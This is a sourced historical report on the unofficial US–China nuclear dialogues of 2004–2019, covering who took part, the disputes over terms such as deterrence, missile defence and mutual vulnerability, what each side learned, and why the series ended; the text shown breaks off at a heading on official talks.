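# Unofficial US–China nuclear dialogues and their use as a model for AI dialogues

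## What were the unofficial US–China nuclear dialogues, and how did they work?

Between 2004 and 2019, American and Chinese nuclear specialists met once or twice a year, usually in Beijing or Hawaii, to discuss their countries' nuclear weapons. The participants were professors, think-tank analysts, retired generals, serving officers and working diplomats, and all of them spoke as individuals rather than for their governments. Official talks on the subject hardly existed, and Brad Roberts called the meetings "essentially the only game in town" in *Taking Stock* (2020), his collection of essays by participants from both countries. Roberts attended most of the meetings and was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defence policy from 2009 to 2013.

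The Beijing meetings were called the China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, and the Hawaii meetings were called the US–China Strategic Dialogue. They had the same sponsor and many of the same participants, and *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reviewed them together as one Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue. David Santoro helped organise the series, and Robert Gromoll, a State Department official who has since retired, took part in many rounds.

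### Tracks and terms

Diplomats classify such meetings by who attends. Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track II (also written Track 2) means unofficial talks among academics, former officials and other private experts. In Track 1.5, serving officials or military officers join the outside experts in a private capacity.

*Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research centre, traces the term "Track 2" to a 1981 magazine article by Joseph Montville, an American diplomat who worked on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and his colleague William Davidson. Wheeler found no firm rule for distinguishing Track 1.5 from Track 2, and people sometimes still call a dialogue Track 2 when only a few officials attend. The distinction is even less clear on the Chinese side. By Wheeler's account, every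 Chinese institution prominent in these talks had some tie to the national security apparatus, so a Chinese "private expert" might well work for a body linked to the army or a ministry.

Four nuclear concepts recurred in the discussions. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. No first use is China's pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a pledge the United States has not made. Mutual vulnerability means that each side could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Strategic stability, in American usage, means that neither side has much incentive to strike first or to race in arms. Chinese speakers often use the term more broadly, for the general state of relations between the two powers. *In Search of Organizing Principle* (Cossa, 2017) records that Chinese participants at a 2017 meeting knew both senses but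 warned that officials in Beijing had the broader one in mind.

Even the word "deterrence" caused misunderstandings. In *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue*, Li Bin (2011), a physicist who had served on a Chinese arms control delegation, explained that China's nuclear scientists translate it as *weishe*, which means "coercion" to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Santoro and Gromoll remembered Chinese participants looking alarmed when an American talked about wanting to "strengthen deterrence".

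### The older channels

Unofficial nuclear contacts were already well established by 2004. The oldest channel, between scientists, began in 1988, when a committee of the US National Academies started meeting the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. The two groups were still meeting in 2020. Hu Side, who chaired the Chinese group, had earlier directed the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. In 2008 the groups published a joint English–Chinese glossary of nuclear terms, an obvious remedy for translation problems like *weishe*. But Li reported in 2011 that China's missile force did not fully accept the glossary.

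A second channel, a conference series run by an institute in Monterey, California, brought together diplomats and technical experts. The State Department sponsored the series from 1998 to 2016. The eighth conference, in April 2016, was a Track 1.5 meeting with five panels on subjects from nuclear security to strategic stability, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Eighth US-China Conference on Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation* (2016).

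The two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories also ran exchanges in the 1990s, which Wheeler counts as Track 1. The directors of the major American laboratories led the US delegations. The exchanges collapsed when a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing warhead secrets. Most accounts date the end to 1998, but some contact must have continued, because American laboratory scientists were visiting China when the committee published its report in May 1999. Hu Side opened a dinner for the visitors with a prepared speech attacking the report. The Chinese laboratories later refused to resume the exchanges until the US government formally acknowledged that they had been beneficial, though the Chinese scientists kept meeting Americans elsewhere.

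The two countries lacked a steady conversation that included their armed forces. Military contacts had resumed in 1994 after a break of several years, but either government might suspend them to show displeasure, and China's did so more often.

### How the series began

In 2002 Bates Gill, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, convened an informal roundtable in Beijing on nuclear issues, including deterrence. Roberts recalled that it went well enough for Gill and others to start lobbying in Washington for a regular dialogue. A study group at the Council on Foreign Relations had recommended deeper talks in 2000.

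The organisers' records give a slightly different start date. CSIS's *Conference on U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2006) traces the series to January 2000 and counts the June 2006 meeting as its third. That allows for only one meeting before 2004, so either CSIS did not count Gill's roundtable or one of the dates is wrong. Pacific Forum's *8th US-China Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2013) begins its history of the series in 2004, as most later accounts do.

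The George W. Bush administration was receptive to the dialogues. Roberts links its support to Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's wish for the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other. But Rumsfeld first used the word in public in October 2005, a year and a half after the first meeting, so "mutual demystification" may be a name the project acquired later. Roberts also acknowledges that the project started without clearly defined objectives.

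Wheeler describes the motives more concretely. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Early in 2002 activists published what they said was a leaked copy of the Pentagon's classified nuclear review, which reportedly named China among the countries for which the United States prepared nuclear targeting plans. The two governments had no effective forum for dealing with the suspicions that followed. An office of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the part of the Defense Department that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction, agreed to fund one.

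The first meeting took place in Beijing on 19 and 20 April 2004, with 29 participants. Hawaii, roughly a halfway point, followed in 2005.

### Money, hosts and guests

Roberts counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Beijing group met every second year until 2008 and about once a year from 2009. DTRA spent about $5 million over fifteen years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. The agency was nearly the only funder, though CSIS's *2008 U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Conference* (2008) notes that the State Department co-sponsored American participation in 2006 and 2008.

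The even split leaves out a March 2017 meeting in Washington, which had more than 40 participants. By Cossa's account, the organisers chose Washington over Beijing because they wanted a better sense of relations under the new Trump administration and because the moment was politically sensitive in China. Beijing hosted a round that August, which *A realistic way forward for the US-China strategic nuclear relationship* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2018) numbers as the eleventh. Santoro and Gromoll list the Washington meeting without a number. Including it probably brings the total to 23.

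CSIS, IDA and the RAND Corporation, another research organisation, ran the American side of the early Beijing meetings. Pacific Forum, a Honolulu institute then affiliated with CSIS, later took over. It also organised the Hawaii meetings jointly with the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university.

The main Chinese host was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies. Former military officers had founded it, and it kept close ties to the PLA. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, the usual partner for the Hawaii meetings in later years, was closest to the foreign ministry. In 2001, Chinese state media introduced the association as the country's first non-governmental disarmament organisation, yet a vice-premier attended the opening and said its job was to convey China's "principled stance and policy" to the world.

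The Americans valued the hosts in large part for these connections. Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs (2014), in *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VIII Report*, credited the association with bringing more senior people to Hawaii and with winning support in China for discussing certain topics. The hosts could also help the Americans meet senior officials in Beijing. During the 2006 visit, the American delegation met an assistant chief of the PLA's general staff and, the next day, Dai Bingguo, a deputy foreign minister.

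Attendance at the Beijing meetings grew from 29 to more than 80. In 2006, retired four-star admirals who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and US nuclear forces led the American team, and a retired lieutenant general led the Chinese team. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who wrote the main Chinese account in Roberts's collection, recalled that from 2009 the Chinese participants came from the general staff, the military academies, the foreign ministry, the weapons laboratories and the nuclear industry. The Hawaii meetings stayed smaller and had a larger share of academics. The June 2014 session there had 13 Chinese participants, the largest Chinese delegation up to then, and more than 25 Americans.

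Sources disagree about when the dialogues became Track 1.5. Yao dates the change in Beijing to 2009. Wheeler also thought the early meetings were closer to Track II, because officials made up only a small part of the American delegation. But CSIS was already using the label "track 1.5" in 2006, and so does the title of Gill's report on the 2004 meeting. In Hawaii, the older label lasted longer. *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue Phase V* (Glosny and Twomey 2010) still described a "track II conference" of analysts and officials. If Track 1.5 only requires that serving officials attend, the Beijing meetings qualified from the start, and the change Yao remembers from 2009 is better understood as a jump in size and rank.

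### Inside the room

The sessions were off the record and closed to the press. At the start of each meeting, the organisers reminded participants that they were speaking in a private capacity and that nobody should quote them by name. American officials repeated this disclaimer before giving a paper. Afterwards, the two sides agreed on a short news release, and the American organisers published summaries that left out speakers' names.

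The rule protected individuals but did not make them independent of their governments. Santoro and Gromoll wrote that no one in the room thought they had carte blanche. According to Li, Chinese experts, including missile force officers, met before each round to compare positions. For the 2014 Hawaii session, the organisers settled the topics with officials on both sides. They also routinely briefed both governments on the results of the dialogues.

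At the early meetings, participants presented formal papers and then took questions. The organisers later added breakout sessions, in which small groups worked on one problem, and tabletop exercises, in which participants played out an imagined crisis. At the 2014 meeting in Hawaii, four panels covered the nuclear environment, force modernisation, crisis management and missile defence. Breakout groups then went through a list of possible confidence-building measures, including having each country notify the other before test launches of missile defences and having Chinese observers join mock inspections under New START, the US–Russian arms treaty.

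Crisis exercises took longer to arrange. The Chinese side at first vetoed escalation as an agenda item. Both delegations eventually agreed that they could speak more freely if the exercise involved fictitious countries, or India and Pakistan. Santoro and Gromoll thought the role-playing and small groups were especially good at getting Chinese participants to talk.

A good deal of the discussion also took place over coffee and meals. Most of the Americans spoke no Chinese, and interpreters were expensive and normally worked only in the formal sessions, so these conversations depended largely on how well the Chinese participants spoke English.

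### The missile officers take their seats

The Americans most wanted to meet officers from the Second Artillery, the PLA branch that operated China's land-based missiles and later became the Rocket Force. Santoro and Gromoll remembered none attending the first few meetings. From the late 2000s, officers sat along the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table, and some presented substantial papers.

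Li described the same progression from the Chinese side, but his account starts with Track 1.5 meetings in the late 1990s, before the DTRA series. At first the force sent observers who mostly handled its foreign relations. Once its leaders felt more at ease with the meetings, they sent professors who taught nuclear strategy at its colleges. Later they let those professors join the discussion while younger scholars watched from the back row.

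Accounts differ on when the Second Artillery first attended. Yao wrote that its members first came in 2009, as back-row observers, but the CSIS record of the June 2006 meeting describes a Second Artillery officer taking part formally "for the first time ever" and regularly volunteering comments. The 2006 record is more reliable on the first appearance because it was written much closer to the event, and Yao's date may mark when attendance became regular. By November 2011, Pacific Forum (2019) noted, the Chinese delegation in Beijing included a Second Artillery major general who was "very interactive throughout the dialogue", and many observers from the force and other military bodies came to listen. Retired officers attended first and active-duty officers followed. Attendance continued until the last Hawaii meeting, in 2019, when no one from the Rocket Force appeared.

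## What did the dialogues achieve, and where did they fail?

The participants spent much of the early meetings working out what the other side's words meant. Santoro and Gromoll estimated that it took four to five years to reach a common understanding of the basic concepts.

### The vocabulary problem

"Deterrence" was the hardest word for the two sides to agree on. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, recalled that Chinese participants would not describe China's modernisation as an effort to strengthen deterrence, because they heard the word as coercion or blackmail. Their objection went beyond translation. According to Roberts, Chinese experts at the early meetings called their strategy "counter-deterrence", by which they meant that China's weapons took the credibility out of other countries' nuclear threats and coerced nobody. They denied that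 China and the United States had a deterrence relationship. An American strategist would have called the same policy deterrence, since it too depends on a threat to retaliate.

The term "strategic stability" raised a different suspicion. Chinese participants understood it more broadly than the Americans did, and wondered whether Americans who asked for stability wanted to stop China's rise. They later explained that they had not fully understood what President Obama wanted to discuss when he proposed official talks on strategic nuclear weapons.

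The most tangible remedy was the scientists' English–Chinese glossary of 2008. According to Wheeler, American and Chinese teams started work on it in 2006, and the drafts were read by reviewers from both countries, chosen for their differing perspectives and technical expertise. Other dialogues, including the DTRA series, also spent long sessions on definitions.

Santoro thought this work improved the discussions considerably, but the two sides still disagreed about some terms and never defined others. Even the US government used "strategic stability" in official documents without defining it. *Check Your Expectations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2017) reports that by August 2017 many Chinese participants were comfortably using the narrower American sense of the term. At that month's meeting, the Americans warned that the Trump administration might abandon the phrase, and it soon did.

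### What each side learned

Once the participants could follow each other, they began to hear about arguments inside the other country. Roberts wrote that in 2008 China's internal debate about no first use "erupted in front of us". The Americans learned that pressure from American weapons on China's small force had led to a high-level review of whether to keep the pledge, drop it or attach conditions. China kept the pledge, and party leaders decided to deal with any weakness first by improving the quality of the force, since a large increase in numbers would contradict China's "peaceful rise". The Chinese experts also disagreed in front of the Americans about how much was enough to deter an attack. Some thought China had to be able to "rain thousands" of weapons on the United States, while others thought an enemy would hold back if it could not be sure of stopping every weapon.

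Some Chinese participants doubted that China's no-first-use pledge could hold if conventional attacks were destroying its nuclear missiles. Others asked whether the pledge covered Taiwan, since Beijing regards the island as part of China. Yao writes in her essay for Roberts's collection that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether the pledge was genuine, though they still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. Santoro and Gromoll are less positive, writing that the Americans thought no first use was a good policy for China to have but gave it little weight because nobody could verify it. Most of the Chinese came to accept that the American refusal to make such a pledge did not mean the United States planned to strike first, but some never did.

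Yao remembered two presentations from the years after 2009 as especially impressive. In one, an American explained how the United States and Russia check each other's compliance with arms treaties. In the other, Hu Side, the former head of China's weapons academy, gave what she called a comprehensive and substantive briefing on the modernisation of China's arsenal. She does not describe its contents, but any such briefing was unusual because Chinese participants normally would not discuss the size of their arsenal or plans for the next ten or fifteen years. One of them compared American questions to those of a house guest who asks to see the bedroom and then looks in the closets.

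At almost every session, the Chinese asked whether the United States would accept mutual vulnerability. Senior Americans replied that it was already an "objective fact". But no president could say so to the public, to Congress, or to allies such as Japan that rely on American nuclear protection. Roberts adds that some US policymakers feared Communist Party leaders would take such a statement for appeasement and act more aggressively in a crisis. The Chinese kept asking, though they seemed partly satisfied that the term "strategic stability" was a tacit yes, so dropping the term took away a reassurance.

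The talks exposed incompatible beliefs about a war over Taiwan. At first, most Chinese experts showed little interest in how such a war might turn nuclear. They assumed that the United States would have to make that decision and would hold back for fear of retaliation. Later discussions revealed that each side expected the other to face the choice between losing and using nuclear weapons first. Each side also believed that it had more at stake and that its threats were therefore more credible. If both governments think this way, they could both press on in a crisis, each waiting for the other to stop.

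A similar problem emerged when the participants discussed space. Some Chinese participants reasoned that American forces depend so heavily on satellites that destroying them quickly would make Washington back down. The Americans answered that such an attack would be highly escalatory and might, in some circumstances, even warrant a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed incredulous, Santoro and Gromoll recalled, and both sides began to take the links between space, cyber and nuclear conflict much more seriously. This is the closest any recorded exchange came to catching a dangerous mistake in time, although it is not known whether the correction reached China's war planners.

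### Why "limited" missile defence did not reassure

American officials had long said that their defences against long-range missiles were limited and "not pointed at China". The defences were meant to stop a handful of North Korean missiles and could not stop an attack as large as Russia or China could launch. Chinese experts dismissed this assurance, and Roberts came to understand why.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that China has 200 warheads, an American first strike would destroy all but 20 of them, and American missile defences can stop about 20.

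| Invented case | Warheads China can launch | Stopped | Getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| China strikes first | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| China retaliates after a first strike | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| China retaliates, having built 300 warheads (10% survive) | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| China retaliates with 200 better-protected warheads (15% survive) | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The American assurance that the defence does not threaten China's deterrent is true in the first case, where China strikes first, but China has promised never to do that. China must therefore judge the defence by how many of the few missiles left after an attack it would stop, and in the second case it stops all of them. American long-range conventional weapons added to Chinese concerns because they might destroy some of the missiles without the United States using a nuclear weapon. Chinese analysts also asked why Washington would not formally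 accept mutual vulnerability if the defence was no threat to their deterrent.

The last two rows show how China could respond. It can protect its warheads better, which is roughly what Party leaders chose in 2008, or it can build more. If only a tenth of the force survives, China needs 100 more warheads to offset each additional ten that the defence can stop, so even a modest improvement in the defence could justify a large build-up. The arithmetic is simplified, since interceptors miss, and anyone who thinks uncertainty alone is enough to deter an attack would worry less about the second row.

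Chinese participants also doubted that the defence would stay small. They argued that the United States could quickly expand a system built against North Korea. They also asked detailed questions about the American THAAD missile-defence batteries in South Korea, including how fast the radar could be re-oriented. "We are not idiots," one PLA participant told the Americans. Roberts notes that Congress later removed the word "limited" from the law setting out missile-defence policy. In 2019 President Trump announced the goal of destroying any missile launched at the United States from anywhere.

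The Americans learned from Chinese presentations in these exchanges that the Chinese participants were particularly concerned about advanced versions of the SM-3, a ship-based interceptor. These might stop Chinese missiles if the ships were stationed near the American mainland. The US Navy did not routinely expect to put the ships there, and Wheeler says most Americans had not appreciated the concern before.

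At the Hawaii meeting in 2011, Linton Brooks, a retired American ambassador, built on an idea of Hu Side's. He proposed that government experts from both countries spend several days together analysing how the American missile defence system would perform against Chinese missiles. The dialogue held parallel briefings on the subject, but Lewis Dunn, another former ambassador who attended many of the meetings, regretted in Roberts's collection that no joint analysis followed. The Chinese also missed a chance in 2017, when the Americans said that North Korea's progress made some expansion of the system unavoidable and that it would help to know "how much is too much" for Beijing. Cossa and colleagues recorded that the Chinese stayed silent.

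### What the talks did not settle

Roberts lists four disappointments. The two sides never agreed on what the risks to strategic stability were or how to reduce them together. They didn't develop a shared picture of a realistic and positive future military relationship. The dialogues also failed to bring about official talks and left many promising topics unexplored. He concedes that it may never have been realistic to expect more.

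Roberts criticises his own government more sharply. He wrote that by 2020 US policy had not adapted to what Americans learned in the meetings. Washington had not changed its assurances on missile defence after hearing why they failed, answered the question about mutual vulnerability, or devised an approach to arms control that might attract China by addressing some of its concerns. He thought that successive administrations had often not worked out their thinking on China because nuclear policy focused mainly on Russia and missile defence on North Korea. He also credits the dialogue with informing US policy, partly by testing reactions to ideas, but both claims can be true only if the information changed very little on the points that mattered most to China.

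The Americans had the same complaint about Beijing. By 2009 the participants had compiled a long list of each country's misperceptions of the other, but found that leaders seemed uninterested in correcting them officially. Sometimes an explanation had the opposite of its intended effect. The Americans objected that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles together, which would make them hard to tell apart in a war. The Chinese replied that American worry made them more confident in the practice.

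The format also had weaknesses. Dunn complained that the group kept returning to old grievances instead of carrying points of agreement from one meeting to the next. Santoro thought that for a long time both sides mostly explained their positions and rarely tried to solve problems outside the crisis exercises.

### Did the talks give warning of China's build-up?

Chinese participants repeatedly said that their country did not want nuclear parity with the United States. Wheeler reports that American visitors heard the same, with qualifications, in separate talks in Beijing in September 2012. Some hosts said China would not build a large force, others said it would accept no ceiling, and none would say whether its force was growing. In August 2017, two Chinese speakers again denied that China was racing to parity. Li Bin repeated the denial in his 2020 essay for Roberts's collection.

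China's nuclear arsenal grew despite the dialogues. In 2020 the Pentagon projected that China's land-based missiles would be able to deliver 200 warheads to the United States by 2025, up from about 20 in 1990. In 2021 analysts reported more than 100 new missile silos under construction in China's western desert, and in 2022 Santoro described a "crash nuclear build-up".

The denials may still have been true. China could expand its force several times over and still have far fewer weapons than the United States. The word "parity" was also ambiguous. Chinese participants pointed out that the PLA's official dictionary defines it as mutual vulnerability, regardless of numbers. Even Roberts, who by 2020 was asking whether China's leaders had chosen a different nuclear course, saw no sign that they wanted to match American numbers.

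The Chinese had also given conditional warnings, which look more important in hindsight. One of the speakers who denied a race to parity in 2017 added that if Washington would not recognise mutual vulnerability, Beijing would conclude that it needed more and better weapons to be taken seriously. Others said that China might not like an arms race but, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford one. At a smaller academic meeting in Beijing in 2019, Chinese experts warned that American activities near China's coast could lead it to increase its number of nuclear weapons. Santoro and Gromoll concluded that what China considered a "minimum" force depended on what the United States did.

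The Americans learned from the talks what might cause a build-up, but little about its timing or scale. The Chinese experts may not have known these details themselves. Roberts noticed a gap between them and their leaders, and he was unsure whether the PLA or the Party was driving the latest expansion. Wheeler had cautioned in 2014 that unofficial talks would not fill gaps in knowledge that China wanted to preserve.

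### Was it worth it?

Roberts calls the dialogue a success that "exceeded expectations", but it began without clear objectives, so there was no firm standard to judge it against. Yao also considers it successful, because it built consensus and taught each side how the other thinks. One of her examples of consensus is that the two countries have to accept some mutual vulnerability. The participants may have agreed on that, but the US government would not say it.

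Santoro and Gromoll call the dialogues a "mixed success" because they improved understanding and built lasting professional relationships but failed to start official talks. Wheeler, writing while the series was still running, thought that American knowledge of China's nuclear intentions had grown in a "modest and slow" way, but that the talks were worth continuing. In 2022, Santoro doubted that anyone could measure their real impact. They might have been small steps towards official dialogue, or talk shops that never changed a decision-maker's mind.

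These assessments all come from people with ties to the dialogues. Roberts and Santoro helped organise the meetings, Yao took part in them, DTRA paid for Santoro and Gromoll's review, and Wheeler's institute had helped run the early Beijing rounds. Still, their evidence that participants learned a great deal is detailed and comes from both countries. There is much less evidence of any effect on policy. Santoro's doubt is strongest for China, where outsiders cannot trace how advice reaches the leadership. For the United States, Roberts's finding that policy did not adapt provides a partial answer.

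Some American experts charged that China got more out of the talks than the United States did. The Americans explained their policies at length and received less in return. Santoro and Gromoll admit that the exchange on missile defence was closer to an American monologue, and that the Chinese deflected questions about their own programme. Roberts reports the view that China also learned to criticise US policy more effectively.

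Santoro and Gromoll reply that most of what the Americans shared was already public, in documents such as the Pentagon's nuclear reviews. China published so little that even a few remarks from its officers and weapons scientists were valuable. They conclude that China learned more, but that what the United States learned was more significant. This answers the complaint about disclosure well but is weaker on expertise, where China probably did gain more. Roberts found that the Chinese community of nuclear specialists had become larger and more sophisticated over the fifteen years, with many young people and new institutions, while the Americans had only replaced those who left.

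### Proposals for a different kind of dialogue

In 2022, Santoro complained that the old meetings diagnosed problems without trying to fix them. He proposed that sponsors pay for studies written jointly by Americans and Chinese, to give each meeting possible solutions to discuss. A 2012 joint study, edited by Dunn, on how to build a stable long-term relationship was a precedent. Santoro also wanted the two chairs to control the discussion tightly and keep it on solving problems.

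He would have put the hardest subjects first: whether stability requires both countries to accept mutual vulnerability, how to keep a crisis from escalating, and which weapons they might agree to limit. He also suggested work on problems outside the bilateral relationship, such as North Korea's arsenal and the danger of nuclear use in Ukraine, partly to build habits of cooperation. Chinese experts had made similar suggestions at a 2020 workshop, including joint analysis of specific problems, with policy recommendations and joint publications.

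Santoro expected an old disagreement about method to get in the way. Americans like to start with working-level arrangements for handling a crisis and let trust build from there, whereas Chinese officials want leaders to settle the core political issues first. He also didn't think good relations among experts were enough, since decades of contact between American and Russian specialists had not prevented the collapse of relations between their governments. He thought it would be "almost pointless" to revive the unofficial meetings unless both sides treated official talks as the goal, and an urgent one.

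## Who ended the main dialogue, and why?

The American sponsor, DTRA, ended the dialogue in March 2020 after the Chinese hosts failed to hold two Beijing rounds in a row. Late in the summer of 2018, the hosts said they were not ready for that autumn's meeting, and a year later they would not commit to a 2019 round. DTRA consulted other parts of the US government and, as Santoro and Gromoll recount, gave the Chinese until March 2020 to reschedule. The deadline passed without a meeting, and the agency formally terminated both the Beijing and the Hawaii series.

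Participants date the ending differently. Roberts writes that DTRA withdrew its support in 2019, while Yao Yunzhu, the retired PLA general, puts the formal termination in March 2020. Both dates could be right if DTRA decided in 2019 but let the deadline pass before making the decision official. Neither Yao nor Santoro and Gromoll blame the COVID-19 pandemic, although the deadline fell in its first months, when few foreign delegations could have travelled to Beijing. By then the hosts had already let two autumns pass without a meeting.

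Sources also disagree about the last meeting in Hawaii. Santoro and Gromoll place it in May 2019 and Yao in June. The organiser's page, Pacific Forum's *11th US-China Strategic Dialogue* (2019), gives 16 to 18 June, on Maui, so Yao is right. The organisers were already pessimistic. In the agenda for the closing session, they mentioned the difficulty of getting people to attend and asked of any further discussions, "Are they worth pursuing?" The Rocket Force did not attend, although the agenda listed a Chinese colonel and a senior colonel among the speakers.

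### Two decades of asking for official talks

Washington's main grievance was older than the series. Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed in 1997 to start a high-level nuclear dialogue, but China was then reluctant to hold one. Elsewhere in the same collection, Roberts lists the failed agreements as 1991, 1996 and 2006, so the exact number is uncertain. In April 2006 President Bush proposed to President Hu that the commander of China's missile force visit the United States and open a dialogue with the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. *How to Make Nuclear Dialogue Happen* (Zhang 2024) dates this proposal to 2005, but Roberts cites the presidents' Oval Office remarks of 20 April 2006.

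Santoro and Gromoll write that China never honoured the 2006 commitment. This is slightly too harsh, because the two defence ministries held an experts' seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon in April 2008. Yao says this was partly a response to the American requests. The ministries agreed to hold another seminar, but later that year the Pentagon decided on an arms sale to Taiwan, China suspended military exchanges in general, and the second seminar never took place.

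The Obama administration tried again. While preparing its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, it gave China a chance to comment, and China declined. The finished review called for talks on strategic stability. Washington then offered China a detailed briefing on the unclassified text, but only in an official meeting, and China declined again. The briefing was a weak inducement because anyone could read the review, and Yao lists briefings on such documents as a regular part of the unofficial meetings.

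By 2013 the administration had been waiting two years for an answer to its invitation. Hopes rose that June, when Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands, California. Many Chinese participants said they would recommend accepting, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda. Beijing still did not accept. The Americans later learned that the Party had rejected what seemed to be the unanimous advice of its experts. One Chinese participant said Beijing "was not listening to us".

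The Chinese gave several reasons for refusing official talks. They expected the Americans to press them for details of their forces, and they feared the talks would make the relationship resemble the one between Washington and Moscow, with nuclear weapons at its centre. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015) reports that at the February 2015 round in Beijing, they also complained that nobody had said clearly what official talks would cover. They ruled out any talks that required China to reveal exact numbers. Some Americans there were open to a first official round with limited transparency, and one admitted that Washington had more preparation to do in case China said yes. Most often, though, the Chinese said only that conditions were not ripe. Lewis Dunn, a former US ambassador, complained that the Americans never found out why conditions weren't ripe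 or when they would be.

### "Track 1.5 is enough"

After years of these requests, the Chinese began to argue that a regular and successful Track 1.5 dialogue made Track 1 unnecessary. In 2015, senior participants called the unofficial discussion "richer" and doubted that officials would have time to examine the issues as deeply.

The Chinese argument was strong if the purpose of talking was to learn. Santoro and Gromoll thought that the better Chinese papers tackled subjects that would be difficult for China to discuss officially. After officials finally met in November 2023, a senior American said, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them." The argument was weak if the purpose was to reach agreements, because participants in an unofficial meeting cannot commit their governments to anything. A Chinese professor can explain why it would help to give notice of missile launches, but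 only the government can agree to do it.

American officials replied that Track 1.5 could not replace Track 1 and that they might stop funding or attending it. Roberts dates the first such signals to about 2013. In 2015 the Americans warned that time was running out, and in 2016 one of them said that patience was "giving way to skepticism".

By 2019, threatening to end the unofficial talks was unlikely to get China to agree to official ones. The Chinese experts would miss the unofficial talks, but many of them already supported official ones. The leaders blocking official talks had shown no sign of caring as much about the unofficial series. They also had reason to doubt the threat, because carrying it out would deprive the United States of a rare source of information about Chinese nuclear thinking. And China had already let the talks lapse on its side by no longer hosting its half of the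 meetings.

An ultimatum might have had a better chance in 2013, when Chinese experts were recommending official talks and could have used a deadline to support their case. Instead, the United States kept funding the dialogue for six more years, and Beijing may have learned to discount the warnings. Roberts lists the need to "make good on its threats" among Washington's reasons for ending the series. If the aim was to bring China to official talks, the result was poor. The next official arms control meeting came more than three and a half years later, and none of the accounts attributes it to the cut-off.

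Zhang, a researcher at the Grandview Institution in Beijing, gives a different account of 2019, when the Trump administration was demanding that China join arms control negotiations with Russia. According to Zhang, the Chinese government refused but said it was willing to consider a dialogue with the United States alone on strategic security and arms control, and Washington did not respond positively. If that is right, the Americans passed up something close to what they had long requested, at about the time they were cutting off the unofficial talks for failing to produce it. Zhang does not say who made the offer or how firm it was, and being willing to "consider" talks is much less than agreeing to a date. Still, Chinese experts told Roberts's workshop in September 2020 that Beijing had a new readiness to talk "on any topic", though opposition continued.

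### Two accounts of the decline

Yao reports that in 2020 the Americans gave the Chinese side three reasons for ending the dialogue. They said that the Chinese host had not responded adequately to repeated calls for another Beijing round, and that China was sending less senior people. They also said that the growth and secrecy of China's arsenal now required official talks, which the dialogues had failed to bring about. Roberts adds that each meeting seemed to produce fewer new insights and that DTRA wanted to spend its limited money on dialogues with allies and partners. Frustration was widespread among the agencies involved, but they did not all agree about what to do.

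The Chinese account puts more weight on American behaviour. The hosts justified the 2018 postponement by citing new US sanctions on the PLA department responsible for developing weapons, and on its head. Yao says that US visas became harder to get and that several Chinese participants were harassed at American airports. Others got in but faced new security restrictions. People began to worry about their personal security and became less keen to come. Li Bin, the physicist, wrote that sanctions had hit organisations that traditionally took part, and he wanted a political assurance that the dialogues were legal. At the 2020 workshop, the Chinese side mostly blamed the Trump administration's combative approach.

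Visa trouble could shrink a Chinese delegation to Hawaii, but Chinese officers do not need American visas to attend a meeting in Beijing. The sanctions better explain the missing Beijing rounds, along with the hosts' increasing difficulty in getting approval, which Roberts mentions. Academics from both countries still met in Beijing for Track II talks in the autumn of 2019, so the city was not closed to American nuclear experts altogether. Apparently the hosts could not get permission for the larger gathering with serving officers and officials.

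The junior Chinese delegation in Hawaii, which the Americans complained about, was partly a result of American policy. Santoro and Gromoll were not sure why the Rocket Force stayed away in 2019, but they thought customs and immigration problems were a more likely reason than protest. The Chinese told them that the PLA would take part again once the dialogues resumed.

The two sides also disagree about when the trouble began. Yao says the "golden times" ended in 2017, when Trump took office. But Roberts saw the limits of the process as early as 2009, and the American warnings of 2015 and 2016 show that Washington was already running out of patience before Trump took office. The meetings themselves broke down only after that. The 2015 round still drew about 80 people, and a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff received some of the Americans.

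### Were the talks insulated from politics?

Santoro and Gromoll write that the dialogues were mostly immune from wider tensions until 2018. China rarely cancelled or postponed a round, and American arms sales to Taiwan led to angry speeches but usually not to long delays. The meeting dates support this. The arms sale that stopped the official nuclear talks in 2008 did not stop the unofficial ones, which met in Beijing in November of 2009, 2010 and 2011. China's host asked to move the November 2014 round to February 2015, but apparently because it clashed with preparations for a summit. The choice of Washington over Beijing in March 2017, partly because of political sensitivities in China, was a clearer sign of strain.

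Political tensions always affected the discussions more than the meeting schedule. As relations worsened after 2013, American participants noticed "an edge in the room", and Chinese participants increasingly described US policy in Asia as containment.

The 2018 sanctions may have done more damage than earlier disputes because they named part of the PLA, and the meetings depended on PLA officers. An arms sale to Taiwan angered the Chinese military but did not penalise its departments. In 2019 Chinese participants argued that the two countries should insulate the nuclear relationship from their other disputes, although their own side had already stopped doing so.

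### Official talks resume, then stop

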